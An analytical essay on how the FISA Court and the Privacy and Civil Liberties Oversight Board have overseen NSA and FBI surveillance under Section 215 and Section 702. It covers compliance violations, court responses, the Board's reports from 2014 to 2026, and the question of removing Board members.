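Judge John Bates, then the court's presiding judge, questioned the government for five months. In response to his concerns, NSA employees reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 internet "transactions" out of more than 13.25 million from a six-month period. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, 5,081 of the sampled transactions contained several messages, and ten of those included a message sent entirely within the United States. The NSA estimated from this that it acquired between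 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions containing a domestic message each year.

The reviewers had not looked for domestic messages among the transactions that contained only one message. When Bates asked about these, the NSA gave no number but said that domestic messages should be no more common there than in the bundles. Bates applied the rate from the bundles, 10 in 5,081 or about 0.2 percent, to the nearly 12 million single-message transactions and got about 23,000 for six months. That meant up to 46,000 more domestic messages a year, several times the NSA's own estimate.

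This was close to an audit, and it shows what a persistent judge can get from an agency that has already admitted a problem. But NSA employees examined the messages and did the counting, and Bates had no way to repeat their work.

Bates held that the NSA's rules for choosing targets were lawful, but that its rules for handling the bundles violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The agency planned to keep most of the bundles for at least five years without marking the ones that contained Americans' private messages. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. The first was the alert list. The second concerned the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as email addressing information. Nearly every record the NSA had generated under that program since 2004 included some data the court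 had not authorized it to collect.

Bates refused to approve the defective part. He gave the government 30 days to correct it, according to Lawfare, a national-security law site. The statute allowed the collection to continue in the meantime. According to a later opinion from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, new rules took effect on October 31 and restricted access to the traffic most likely to contain domestic messages. The court found that the government had corrected the defects, and it approved the collection.

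Bates's October opinion also allowed the NSA and the CIA to search their Section 702 data for Americans, except for upstream data, which the government promised not to search this way. Until then the NSA had been all but barred from such searches. Bates reasoned that the court had long accepted a similar rule for the FBI.

### Forbidden searches and the end of "about" collection

NSA analysts searched it anyway, and the government told the court so on October 24, 2016, four weeks after submitting that year's certifications. According to Lawfare, the agency's inspector general had found the improper searches "widespread" in every period he examined. The numbers of analysts and searches are redacted in the published opinion, but it does include the NSA's estimate that about 85 percent of one group of searches, made with a single tool between November 2015 and May 2016, broke the rules.

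The NSA's inspector general had reported on the problem that January, but the government did not mention his review at an October 4 hearing on whether to approve another year of surveillance. Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the searches a very serious Fourth Amendment issue.

Collyer twice extended her deadline for deciding, into the following spring, and the previous year's authority remained in force in the meantime. On March 30, 2017, the government filed amended procedures with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The NSA would stop "about" collection under Section 702 and delete most of the upstream internet data it had already gathered. Wheeler pointed out in *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law* that the agency could still collect "about" messages overseas, outside Section 702. Collyer approved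 the amended certifications on April 26, according to Georgetown Law's catalogue of the court's rulings.

The NSA gave up a whole category of collection, the largest concession in the episodes the court has published. But the new procedures also lifted the ban that its analysts had been violating, so the NSA could now search upstream data for Americans under the same rules as its other Section 702 data. This was defensible because, without the "about" messages, the remaining data held fewer messages from people with no connection to a target.

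### The FBI's searches

The FBI may search Section 702 data only if a search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In October 2018, Judge James Boasberg refused to approve the FBI's search rules, partly because agents did not have to write down why they were looking for an American. One incident he considered was from March 2017, when the FBI, against the advice of its own lawyers, ran searches using more than 70,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers of people with access to FBI facilities. The government appealed and lost, and in 2019 the FBI agreed to have agents record their reasons in writing.

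Written reasons make improper searches easier to find, and Justice Department reviewers found many. In September 2021, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued its *Order In Response to Querying Violations*. According to Haska (2024), the order required the FBI, among other things, to explain how it interpreted parts of the rules and to assess whether its systems and practices complied with Section 702.

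Judge Rudolph Contreras described about 278,000 improper FBI searches in an April 2022 opinion, which the government published 13 months later. According to Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023), one analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department decided that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to be allowed.

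An improper search doesn't necessarily mean that anyone read a private message. The department told the court that another set of searches had not led anyone to open raw Section 702 information. The donors' case is still troubling because an analyst could search for a politician's supporters without asking anyone outside the FBI.

Contreras approved the surveillance again. In 2021, the FBI had stopped its software from automatically including Section 702 data in searches, so agents had to choose to include it. The FBI had also begun to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The judge thought these measures were promising, but warned that if they failed, the court might have to limit how many FBI employees could see the data.

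Congress wrote several of these measures into law in April 2024 and added others. FBI employees must now record the reason for a search before each search, and a supervisor or lawyer must approve every search for an American. Searches for elected officials, political organizations or journalists need higher-level approval. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions such as a threat to life, and the Justice Department must audit each search for an American within 180 days. The House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212-212 tie. According to the Brennan Center, agencies have run improper searches for members of Congress, a congressional chief of staff and journalists.

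The FBI's searches for Americans fell from nearly three million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later and about 5,500 in the year to November 2024, according to ODNI's yearly counts. Part of the fall means little, because a single investigation of foreign hacking accounted for well over half of the 2021 total, and the change in the software's default setting removed searches that agents had never meant to make. The counts may also miss searches that agents made through filter tools, the subject of the court's March 2026 ruling.

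The 2024 law also required the Justice Department's inspector general to examine how the FBI was applying the rules. The review, published in October 2025, concluded that the widespread improper searching of earlier years had ended. It also found that the FBI's internal auditing office was understaffed, which is a serious weakness because that office helps find the violations that the Justice Department later reports to the court.

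### The Carter Page applications

In all these cases the agencies eventually reported their own violations. The Carter Page wiretap is different because an investigator from outside the reporting chain compared what the FBI had told the court with the FBI's files.

Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia, and the court approved surveillance of him in October 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017. Four different judges signed the orders. The government never charged Page with a crime.

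In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, seven of them in the first. The FBI had told the judges about Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers but not that the CIA had approved him as a contact for several years, or that he had told the CIA about some of those meetings. It had overstated how far the past reporting of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had been corroborated. When the FBI interviewed Steele's main source in January 2017, the source contradicted important parts of Steele's reports about Page, but the FBI didn't mention this in the next two renewals. It also left out Page's statement to an FBI informant that he had never spoken to the campaign chairman he was supposedly conspiring with.

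Before the last renewal, an FBI agent asked whether Page had ever been a CIA source. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, added the words "and not a source" to a CIA email on the subject before forwarding it. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received a year's probation. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but was not satisfied with the explanations for the errors.

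The reporting process worked badly in this case. In July 2018 the Justice Department sent the court a letter disclosing some of the omissions, but maintained that the applications had still established probable cause. The department conceded only after the inspector general's report that the last two of the four orders had been invalid, and it took no position on the first two.

In December 2019 Collyer, then the presiding judge, wrote that the FBI's conduct called into question the reliability of its other applications, and ordered the government to explain how it would prevent a repeat. Boasberg, who succeeded her, appointed David Kris, a former head of the National Security Division, as amicus to assess the FBI's answer. The government agreed to lock away the information it had collected on Page. In March 2020 Boasberg barred Justice Department and FBI employees under disciplinary or criminal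 review for their FISA work from taking part in new applications.

Later that month the inspector general published the first results of an audit of 29 applications other than Page's, all aimed at Americans. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file with a document supporting each fact they state to the court. The FBI introduced these files in 2001, after the government admitted errors in some 75 earlier applications. The FBI couldn't find the files for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and around 65 in the worst.

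The audit revealed widespread carelessness, but not 29 more cases like Page's. An unsupported statement may be true, and the FBI sometimes found the missing document later. After checking all 29 applications, the Justice Department and the FBI reported 209 errors, four of which they considered material, and the department did not think any of the orders had been invalid. In his final report, in September 2021, the inspector general counted more than 400 failures to follow the file procedure.

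It would probably have missed another case like Page's, though. The auditors checked whether the FBI had evidence for what it told the judge, but the worst failures in Page's case were facts it left out. An application can omit the most important fact even if the file has a document supporting every sentence. To find such omissions, an auditor has to read the whole investigative file and ask what the judge would have wanted to know.

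The Page case provides the comparison needed to show that judges defer to the FBI on facts. Four judges relied on the FBI's account, and none noticed that it was seriously incomplete.

### What the court can order

The court most often responds to a violation by adding conditions and requiring more reports. When the NSA's metadata violations continued in 2009, Walton renewed the authority in June with new reporting duties and tighter privacy rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (June 2009)*. The added reports make later violations harder to overlook, but they are written by the same agency that has just misinformed the court.

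The court has more power over data that an agency has already collected unlawfully. FISA makes it a crime to use or disclose information from electronic surveillance if one knows, or has reason to know, that no statute authorized the surveillance. Bates relied on this provision when the government wanted to keep using internet metadata gathered outside the court's orders. He also raised it in the upstream case, and in 2012 the NSA decided to purge the upstream data it had acquired before the new rules took effect. An official who ignores a judge's doubts about such data may risk prosecution, so the court can get the data destroyed without directly ordering it.

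Delaying a decision puts less pressure on the government than one might expect. Bates extended his deadline three times in 2011, and surveillance continued throughout. The government asked for the first two extensions. Bates had meant the third to last only a week, but the government said that for technical reasons such a short extension would disrupt the change from one certification to the next, so he extended the deadline to October 10. The delay in 2017 may have helped produce the NSA's concession on "about" collection, but the agency did not have to stop collecting while it decided.

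The court punishes individuals even more rarely. Walton mentioned contempt in 2009, but no published opinion shows the court holding an official in contempt over a surveillance violation. The court once barred an FBI agent from appearing before it, after the inaccurate applications that led to the 2001 file procedure. An ordinary criminal court punished Clinesmith.

### Discipline or repeated approval

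Defenders of the court can point to changes that agencies would probably not have made on their own. The NSA lost unrestricted access to its phone records for half a year, deleted years of upstream data and abandoned "about" collection. The FBI fought Boasberg's demand for written reasons all the way to the Court of Review before accepting it. The judges also kept up their supervision after the first rebuke. Expert testimony by the law professor Peter Swire, published by Alston & Bird, describes a series of compliance orders in the 2009 phone-record case. Even a critical post on the emptywheel blog, *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer's Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion*, says that the court has long exercised some control over the executive and has at times been stricter than criminal courts.

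The same post condemns the 2017 approval, however, and the case against the court is strong. The court renewed the phone-record program dozens of times, roughly every 90 days, and kept renewing it after Walton found that its privacy rules had never worked. The history of the internet metadata program is worse. The NSA collected unauthorized data for about five years while repeatedly assuring the court that it had not. After the program lapsed, Bates let it resume in an opinion generally dated to 2010, on terms that allowed the volume of collection to grow 11 to 24 times. If agencies expect the court to reapprove a program regardless of what violations are found, they have less reason to look hard for their own.

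In the published record, the court almost always approves a program again after objecting to it. Its objections still have an effect, because the program it approves often has stricter rules than the one it criticized. The court has been much less successful at making agencies follow those rules between approvals. The NSA broke the limits on phone-record searches for more than two years before anyone told the court, and it broke the promise about upstream data in the same way.

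The FBI's recent improvement is the best evidence that this can change, but the court was not solely responsible for it. The Bureau tightened its procedures after the judges complained, but also while Section 702 was about to expire and members of both parties were threatening to let it lapse. A drop in reported violations would not by itself show that agents were behaving better, because the number would also fall if the FBI had too few auditors to find violations.

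## What the Board can see, and what its advice has changed

When Judge Walton questioned the value of the phone-records program in 2009, he could only ask the NSA for a better explanation. He had no staff to go through the FBI's investigations and check whether the records had helped. Five years later, the Board did roughly that kind of review. It had a legal right to see the agencies' files but could not make the agencies act on what it found.

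### Access without command

The U.S. Code gives the Board access to any relevant executive agency records, including classified ones, that it decides it needs. The Board may also interview any federal employee. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the Board reports the refusal to the agency's head, who must ensure that the Board gets the material. The 2004 law that created the Board let either the Attorney General or the Director of National Intelligence withhold information, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts. The 2007 rewrite of the law contains neither exception, but it has no provision for what happens if the agency head also refuses.

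The Board has less power over anyone outside the executive branch, such as a telephone company. A majority of its members may ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The Attorney General has 30 days to issue it or explain in writing why not, and must notify the Judiciary Committees of both houses if the request is refused or narrowed. In 2007 Congress considered giving the Board its own subpoena power but decided against it. The Attorney General, who oversees the FBI and whose department defends the surveillance in court, therefore decides whether the Board can compel a company to describe its part in it.

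The Board can only advise, so its influence depends largely on its regular reports to the President and Congress. These must include the views of members who disagreed. They must also list any proposal that the government carried out against the Board's advice, so Congress may learn when an agency ignores it.

The Board's remit covers only efforts to protect the country from terrorism. It has been able to review Section 702 because countering terrorism is one of that program's purposes, along with monitoring foreign governments and, more recently, drug traffickers. A program aimed solely at foreign spies would fall outside the Board's remit.

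In December 2015, Congress further limited the Board's access by specifying that it has no right to information about covert action. Covert action means operations to influence events abroad in which the United States intends to hide its role. Ordinary intelligence gathering doesn't count, so most surveillance is still open to the Board. But the Board could be denied information about a secret operation to sabotage a terrorist group's computers, even though it serves counterterrorism.

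The Board is also small. Only the chairman works full-time, and the other four members are paid by the day. Congress authorized $5 million for the Board in 2008, rising to $10 million in 2011, and left later amounts open. The Board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, so it didn't function during that time.

### One review, from leak to publication

The Board began its first full review of a program because of a leak. Its four part-time members had already picked Section 702 as a priority when the *Guardian* revealed the bulk collection of phone records on June 5, 2013. David Medine had taken office as chairman a week earlier. Thirteen senators from both parties soon asked the Board to investigate the two programs and write an unclassified report. President Obama met with the members later that month, and the House minority leader asked them to look at the FISA Court as well.

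The Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes the access its members had. Officials from five agencies and departments, including the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, gave them classified briefings, and the NSA showed them how the phone-records program worked. The members also read classified FISA Court opinions and inspector general reports, and said the agencies cooperated fully throughout.

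They also worked in public, which the FISA Court almost never does. At a workshop in July 2013 they heard from a former FISA Court judge, technologists, academics and civil-liberties advocates. In November they held a hearing with government officials to find out whether the reforms they were considering would have consequences they hadn't foreseen.

Before publishing its report, the Board sent its description of the FISA Court to the court's staff, and parts of its analysis of the program's effectiveness to the intelligence agencies, so that they could check the facts. It did not show either group its conclusions. The Board shared more with the White House, briefing senior officials in December, sending them nearly final chapters in early January, and meeting the President on January 8. The President announced his own changes to the program on January 17, six days before the Board published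 its report.

The intelligence agencies then reviewed the text for classified information, but the members wrote that this did not change their analysis or recommendations. That was an improvement on 2007, when the Board was still part of the Executive Office of the President. The White House made more than 200 revisions to its first annual report that year, and one member resigned over them.

The review took a little over seven months. Medine presented the results to the House Judiciary Committee on February 4 (Medine (2014), *Statement of David Medine*), and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing eight days later. The record of the Senate hearing, the U.S. Senate's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, contains one set of written answers from the three members of the majority and another from Elisebeth Collins Cook, who had dissented. Senators could compare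 both sides of an argument about a secret program, which they can rarely do with a FISA Court ruling.

### Two readings of one statute

The phone-records program rested on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which allowed the FBI to ask the FISA Court for business records that were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted, without a written explanation, that the calling records of nearly everyone in the country met this test. In 2008 it wrote an opinion on a narrower question, whether another statute protecting phone records prohibited the collection. It did not explain its reading of Section 215 until August 2013, after seven years of renewals and two months after the leak.

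Judge Claire Eagan, who wrote that opinion, reasoned that the NSA could find unknown terrorists' contacts only by searching a complete set of records, so the complete set was relevant to the search for terrorists. She found that callers had no constitutional protection for the records, because the Supreme Court had held in 1979 that people give up their privacy in the numbers they dial when they share them with the phone company. She also noted that Congress had extended Section 215 after the executive offered to tell members how the court read it. Under a familiar rule of interpretation, a legislature that re-enacts a law adopts its settled reading.

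Three of the Board's five members, Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, rejected this reading. They believed the officials had acted in good faith, but they wrote that the program bore "almost no resemblance" to what the statute describes, in a passage that Techdirt (2014) reproduced. They found four mismatches:

- The records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them.
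- If every call in the country is relevant because one of them might turn out to matter, the word "relevant" no longer excludes anything.
- The statute covers records that a company already has, but the court was ordering companies to hand over new records every day.
- It lets the FBI obtain records, and here the NSA was obtaining them.

The last two points are easy to check against the statute, and a lawyer opposing the government would probably have raised them at the first hearing.

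The majority also rejected the argument that Congress had adopted the government's reading of the law by re-enacting it. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, they objected that applying the re-enactment rule here would undermine the public's ability to know what the law is. The government had kept its reading secret, so voters could not hold their representatives responsible for adopting it.

The majority based its finding of illegality on the statute. It wrote that the program raised concerns under the First and Fourth Amendments, but accepted that officials could rely on the Supreme Court's existing decisions about phone records. Techdirt overstated the finding when it reported that the majority had also found the program unconstitutional.

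Cook and Rachel Brand, both former Justice Department officials, dissented. Brand argued that the government's reading was at least reasonable, since officials of two administrations had adopted it and more than a dozen judges had accepted it. She thought a small advisory board should leave such a question to the courts. Her argument for deference on the law would have been stronger if those judges had heard an opposing argument before accepting the government's reading.

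In May 2015 the Second Circuit, an ordinary appeals court that had heard both sides, agreed with the Board's majority about the statute in *ACLU v. Clapper*. It held that the government's idea of relevance was unprecedented and would allow bulk collection of almost any kind of record. It also refused to treat Congress's re-enactment of the statute as approval of an interpretation that the public and many members of Congress had not known about. The judges did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they did not stop it, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating what to do.

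In June 2015 Judge Michael Mosman of the FISA Court approved the collection for a final transition period that Congress had allowed. He noted that the Second Circuit's rulings did not bind him and that he disagreed with its analysis. By then the FISA Court's judges could read the opposing view in a published opinion, so the disagreement can't be explained simply by the secret court never having heard it.

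### Did the phone records help?

The Board went further than any judge had in testing whether the program worked. After the leak, intelligence officials defended the NSA's programs with a list of 54 cases in which one or both had contributed to a success. Twelve involved the phone records, and the Board examined each of these, asking what investigators would have known without the program.

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a militant group in Somalia. He wasn't planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

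The records gave investigators extra leads about the contacts of people they already suspected, and sometimes showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. But the leads largely duplicated what the FBI could learn by ordinary means.

A privacy group's summary, EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), describes the Board as unanimous that the program had "not proven useful" in identifying unknown terrorists or plots. Members disagreed about how much this mattered. Brand thought it wrong to judge a preventive program by whether it had already stopped an attack, since it might stop the next one. Cook thought the majority had undervalued how much the records helped investigators decide which suspects to pursue first.

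Brand's point is fair, since an unused fire extinguisher isn't useless. But it is hard to see what evidence could count against a program defended in this way. The agencies themselves had put forward the list of past successes, and the majority checked the claim they had made. Walton had doubted a similar claim in 2009 but deferred to it.

### What Congress changed

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215. From late November the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the FISA Court's approval to obtain those connected to a particular suspect. The Act's amicus also resembles the "Special Advocate" proposed in the Board's report, whom judges could call on in important cases.

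The Board's share of the credit for this is uncertain. In a 2025 court brief co-written by the Brennan Center (*Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellees*), eleven members of Congress called the Board's report "instrumental" in the decision to end the program. They were arguing for the Board's independence, so they had a reason to stress its influence. The program also ended because the leak had made it a public scandal, the Second Circuit had ruled against it, and its legal authority was about to expire. In December 2013, a separate panel appointed by Obama, which included the law professor Peter Swire, had recommended that the government stop storing the records.

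The executive was slower than Congress to take the advice. Obama adopted some limits at once, such as requiring a judge's approval before the NSA searched the records. But in January 2015 the Board pointed out that he had still not ended the program, which he could have done at any time without Congress. His administration kept asking the FISA Court to renew it until the deadline in the new law.

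Congress also followed the Board's advice only in part. The Board's majority wanted to end the program and thought investigators could rely on their existing powers to request records. Congress instead replaced it with a narrower program, which the Board later had the chance to examine.

From 2017 until the NSA suspended its new phone records program in 2019, faults in the data that phone companies sent the agency affected a large number of records (PCLOB). In a review published in 2020, the Board examined every reported violation and data problem and found no intentional abuse. It also found that the program had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those two led to a new investigation. The program's legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

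Members under a different chairman used much the same method on a different program and again found little benefit, which strengthens the case for the first test.

### Section 702 in 2014: approval with conditions

The Board's second report of 2014, published in July, was much more favorable to Section 702. All five members found that the statute authorized the program and that its core satisfied the Fourth Amendment. They thought some features, including "about" collection and searches for Americans, came close to the constitutional limit.

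The Board found the Section 702 program valuable after reviewing about fifty counterterrorism cases. In some thirty of them, the government first learned of a terrorist or plot from Section 702 information, and in about twenty the information supported an existing investigation. The Board had used a similar test to condemn the phone-records program six months earlier, so it could credibly claim that it wasn't just repeating what the agencies had told it.

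The members disagreed over searches for Americans. Medine and Wald wanted the FISA Court to approve each American's name or address before an agency used it to search for foreign intelligence. Brand and Cook thought much smaller changes would be enough. The Board settled on ten recommendations, including written reasons for searches by the NSA and the CIA, clearer rules for the FBI, and yearly counts showing how much of Americans' communication the NSA collected.

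In February 2016 the Board reported that the government had acted, at least in part, on all 22 recommendations from its two 2014 reports. This is a good record for a body that can't give orders, but the Board was assessing the success of its own advice, and "in part" could mean anything from a small step to nearly full adoption. The NSA and the CIA began to require written reasons. But when the Board returned to the subject in 2023, the government had still not produced an estimate of how many Americans' messages it collected under Section 702.

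In his own brief in the same case (Swire (2025), in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees*), Swire observes that Congress significantly amended Section 702 after the 2014 report. Among other things, the amendments required each agency to have separate search rules and to record every search term for an American. But Congress did not pass them until January 2018, after the NSA's forbidden searches of upstream data had come to light, so the report was at most one of several causes.

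Those searches also show the limits of the Board's access. In 2014, the Board's members praised the rigor of the government's efforts to stay within the rules, two years before the government admitted how common the forbidden searches were. The public record doesn't establish how many took place while the Board was looking, but a right to see any file is of limited use for finding a violation that the agency hasn't yet noticed or recorded.

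### 2023: a divided Board

The Board's report of September 2023 came after years of improper FBI searches. All five members still considered Section 702 valuable and wanted Congress to renew it, but they split three to two over nearly every proposed restriction on searches for Americans.

The majority (Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc) judged the value of searches for Americans separately from the value of the program. They had asked the agencies for examples of such searches that had produced important results, and received few. The most convincing examples were searches for victims of foreign hacking.

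Their main recommendation revived an idea that Medine and Wald had proposed without success in 2014. Officials would need the FISA Court's approval to read the results of a search for an American, except in an emergency or with that American's consent. If officials were looking for foreign intelligence, the judge would apply the existing standard, that the search was reasonably likely to find some. If they were looking for evidence of a crime, they would have to show probable cause.

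Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno dissented. They argued that the government had already collected the messages lawfully, so the Constitution did not require a judge's approval to look at them. Investigators often run these searches at the start, to learn whether a tip is worth pursuing, when they may know too little to satisfy a judge. The dissenters therefore thought the requirement would in practice end many useful searches.

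This objection is stronger against a probable-cause requirement than against the standard the majority proposed for foreign intelligence. FBI employees already had to meet that standard. Under the proposal, they would also have had to convince a judge that they had met it, which takes time but doesn't require more evidence.

Congress took the milder parts of the advice. Its April 2024 reforms banned "about" collection for good, gave the amicus a regular part in the yearly review and tightened the FBI's internal approvals. They left out a warrant requirement, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) noted. The FBI had introduced several of the new rules on its own before Congress wrote them into law, so it's hard to say how many of them came from the Board.

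### 2026: a staff report

The third account of Section 702, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), has a different standing from the other two because the Board never voted on it. The Board had approved the project in December 2024, while it still had a quorum. By the time the staff finished, in April 2026, the only member left was Williams, who had dissented from the previous report. The staff published the report under a policy the Board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum.

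| | 2014 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Five members, unanimous on the main findings | Five members, split 3–2 on searches for Americans | Staff, with one member in office and no vote |
| Value of the program | High | High | High |
| Searches for Americans | Close to the constitutional limit; record reasons | Require the FISA Court's approval | Valuable; the FBI may now run too few |
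| Recommendations | 10 | 19 | No separate list |
| What followed | Agencies adopted most, at least in part | Congress adopted milder reforms in 2024, without court approval | Section 702 expired in June 2026 |

The staff set out to describe changes since 2023. The clearest was a drop in the FBI's searches for Americans. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for them in 2025, 87 percent fewer than the roughly 57,000 in 2023 but about a third more than in 2024. ODNI described the increase from 2024 as slight. "Sensitive" searches, such as those for politicians, journalists or religious groups, rose more sharply, from 227 to 839. The older totals leave out what analysts viewed through the FBI's filter tool, as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) noted, citing the *New York Times*.

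Compliance had improved as well. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans in the year after the 2024 law followed all the rules. At that period's volume, the rest would be roughly 75 improper searches, compared with hundreds of thousands in some earlier years. The audits cover every search the FBI labels as a search for an American, so they would miss one that an analyst wrongly labeled as foreign.

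The staff could learn things that official statistics don't show. For example, they found that the FBI can search messages from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, or some 10,600 people and groups in 2025. But a right of access doesn't help when the agency itself can't produce the data. When the staff asked how a 2021 software change had affected the FBI's searches for foreigners, the Bureau replied that it could not reconstruct the data because it had shut down an important system and lost employees.

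Nextgov found the report's emphasis unusual for a watchdog that had historically worried about misuse. The staff welcomed the fall in searches as a sign that the reforms were deterring unnecessary ones, but warned that the FBI might be missing threats by running too few. The Justice Department had suggested that employees might hold back because of the paperwork, weariness with constant audits, and fear of punishment for an honest mistake.

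The concern is reasonable, since a rule that discourages bad searches will probably discourage some good ones, but there is little evidence for it. Neither the department nor the FBI had systematically studied why the numbers fell, and the inspector general's witnesses had relied mostly on anecdotes and conversations. In discussing the problem, the staff cited no threat that the FBI had missed because someone decided against a search.

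They were similarly concerned that the government might be underusing Section 702 to vet foreign travelers, though they acknowledged that the 2024 law does not require it to check every traveler. Under its statute, the Board must weigh the need for counterterrorism powers against privacy, so it isn't neglecting its duty when it sometimes asks for more surveillance. But the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department can all argue for more surveillance themselves.

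### When the Board takes the agencies' word

The 2026 report relied much more heavily on the agencies' claims about the value of Section 702 than the 2014 reports did. According to the report, 63 percent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA, up from 59 percent the year before. It also cited the director of the CIA, who told Congress that Section 702 was responsible for 70 percent of his agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons and 90 percent of its successful interdictions of synthetic drugs.

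Such numbers measure how often the agencies use the program. An article counts toward the 63 percent even if Section 702 supplied only one detail, which three other sources confirmed. The figure also has little bearing on the Board's main dispute, which was about searches for Americans. Nearly everyone on the Board had agreed since 2014 that the program as a whole was valuable, and an article about the Iranian leadership may well have involved no searches for Americans.

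Many of the successes came from a list of short case descriptions that ODNI had prepared for the Board. The cases include a planned attack by Islamic State sympathizers on a concert in Europe and the return of several American hostages. They may be just as the agencies described them, and the classified version of the report contains more detail. In public, however, the staff did not ask what would have happened in each case without the program, as the Board had done with the phone records.

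They came closest with a 2023 case in which the FBI stopped an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites to attack. The FBI had searched Section 702 data for him soon after he first came to its attention, and repeated searches helped it track him as he moved between messaging services. This is a strong example of the kind the majority had asked for in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether a judge could have approved the searches in time or whether the emergency exception would have covered them.

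The Volokh Conspiracy nevertheless suggested that the report might reassure members of Congress who were reluctant to renew Section 702 without evidence that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith. The report offers some support for this view on compliance, because the staff drew on audits and on findings by the inspector general and the FISA Court. Its account of Section 702's value mostly repeats the agencies' own assessment.

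The Board had sometimes been open to this criticism even when all its seats were filled. In 2020 it completed a classified review of XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet traffic. LeBlanc voted against the report and later complained publicly that his colleagues had described the tool without really investigating it or exercising any judgment of their own. Brand and Cook had made the opposite objection in 2014, that the Board was too ready to substitute its judgment for the government's.

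The Board's two best-known split votes, in 2014 and 2023, followed party lines, with three Democrats in the majority and two Republicans in dissent. All five members had the same access to the same files. How hard the Board tested the government's claims depended heavily on which members the President had appointed.

### How the courts use the Board's reports

Ordinary judges who must rule on secret surveillance often learn how it works from the Board's reports, an effect that Congress may not have planned. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a case about a man who had tried to join a terrorist group, the Second Circuit drew its account of the Section 702 program "in large part" from the Board's 2014 report, and explained that many of the program's procedures were still highly classified. The district court in Washington lists three other federal appeals courts that have relied on the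 Board's reports in a similar way.

Swire goes further and writes that courts have relied on the reports when finding violations of law. That is true of the phone records program, but the government won most of the Section 702 cases he cites. Three appeals courts, including the one in *Hasbajrami*, have held that the government needs no warrant to collect Americans' messages with foreign targets. The Board's description of the program helped those judges understand it.

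*Hasbajrami* did produce one important ruling the other way. The Second Circuit accepted the collection but sent the case back for more facts about the later searches. In a decision that became public in January 2025, the trial judge held that some of the FBI's searches for Hasbajrami's messages had required a warrant, although she did not exclude the evidence. The appeals court had learned from the Board's public report that such searches took place and what rules governed them, but the judge needed the government's classified records to find out what the FBI had searched for in his case.

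## Who can remove or silence an overseer

The Board's conclusions depend heavily on who its members are, so it matters who can remove them. In January 2025 the President dismissed three of its four sitting members, and the courts are still considering whether he had that power.

### The first Board

Under the 2004 law, the Board was part of the Executive Office of the President and worked under the President's "general supervision". The Senate confirmed only the chairman and vice chairman, and the President chose the other three members alone. All five served "at the pleasure of the President", so he could dismiss any of them without giving a reason.

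The White House controlled the Board's first annual report without dismissing anyone. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the White House edited the report in 2007 without the members' prior knowledge. One edit deleted a passage on anti-terrorism programs that intelligence officials considered "potentially problematic" for civil liberties. Lanny Davis, the Board's only Democrat, resigned over the edits. He told a House subcommittee that July that the members could not be independent overseers while the White House treated them as part of its staff.

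The White House's editing was probably lawful, because Congress had made the Board one of the President's own offices, and a White House normally checks what those offices send to Congress. In August 2007, Congress therefore made the Board an independent agency within the executive branch, with the appointment rules and fixed terms it has now. It also deleted the clauses that placed the Board under the President's supervision and had members serve at the President's pleasure, and told the President to choose members for their expertise in privacy and civil liberties.

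Congress did not add an express removal protection, a rule that lets the President dismiss an official only for stated causes. It had written one for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices. Since 1914, the FTC's law had allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The omission made no practical difference for more than seventeen years, because no President tried to dismiss a member.

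### Empty seats

The 2007 reform made the Board's members more independent but also made it easier for the Board to lose its quorum. Under the old law, a President could fill three seats, enough for a quorum, without the Senate. Since 2007, every seat has needed both a nomination and a Senate vote, so delay by either the President or the Senate can stop the Board's official work.

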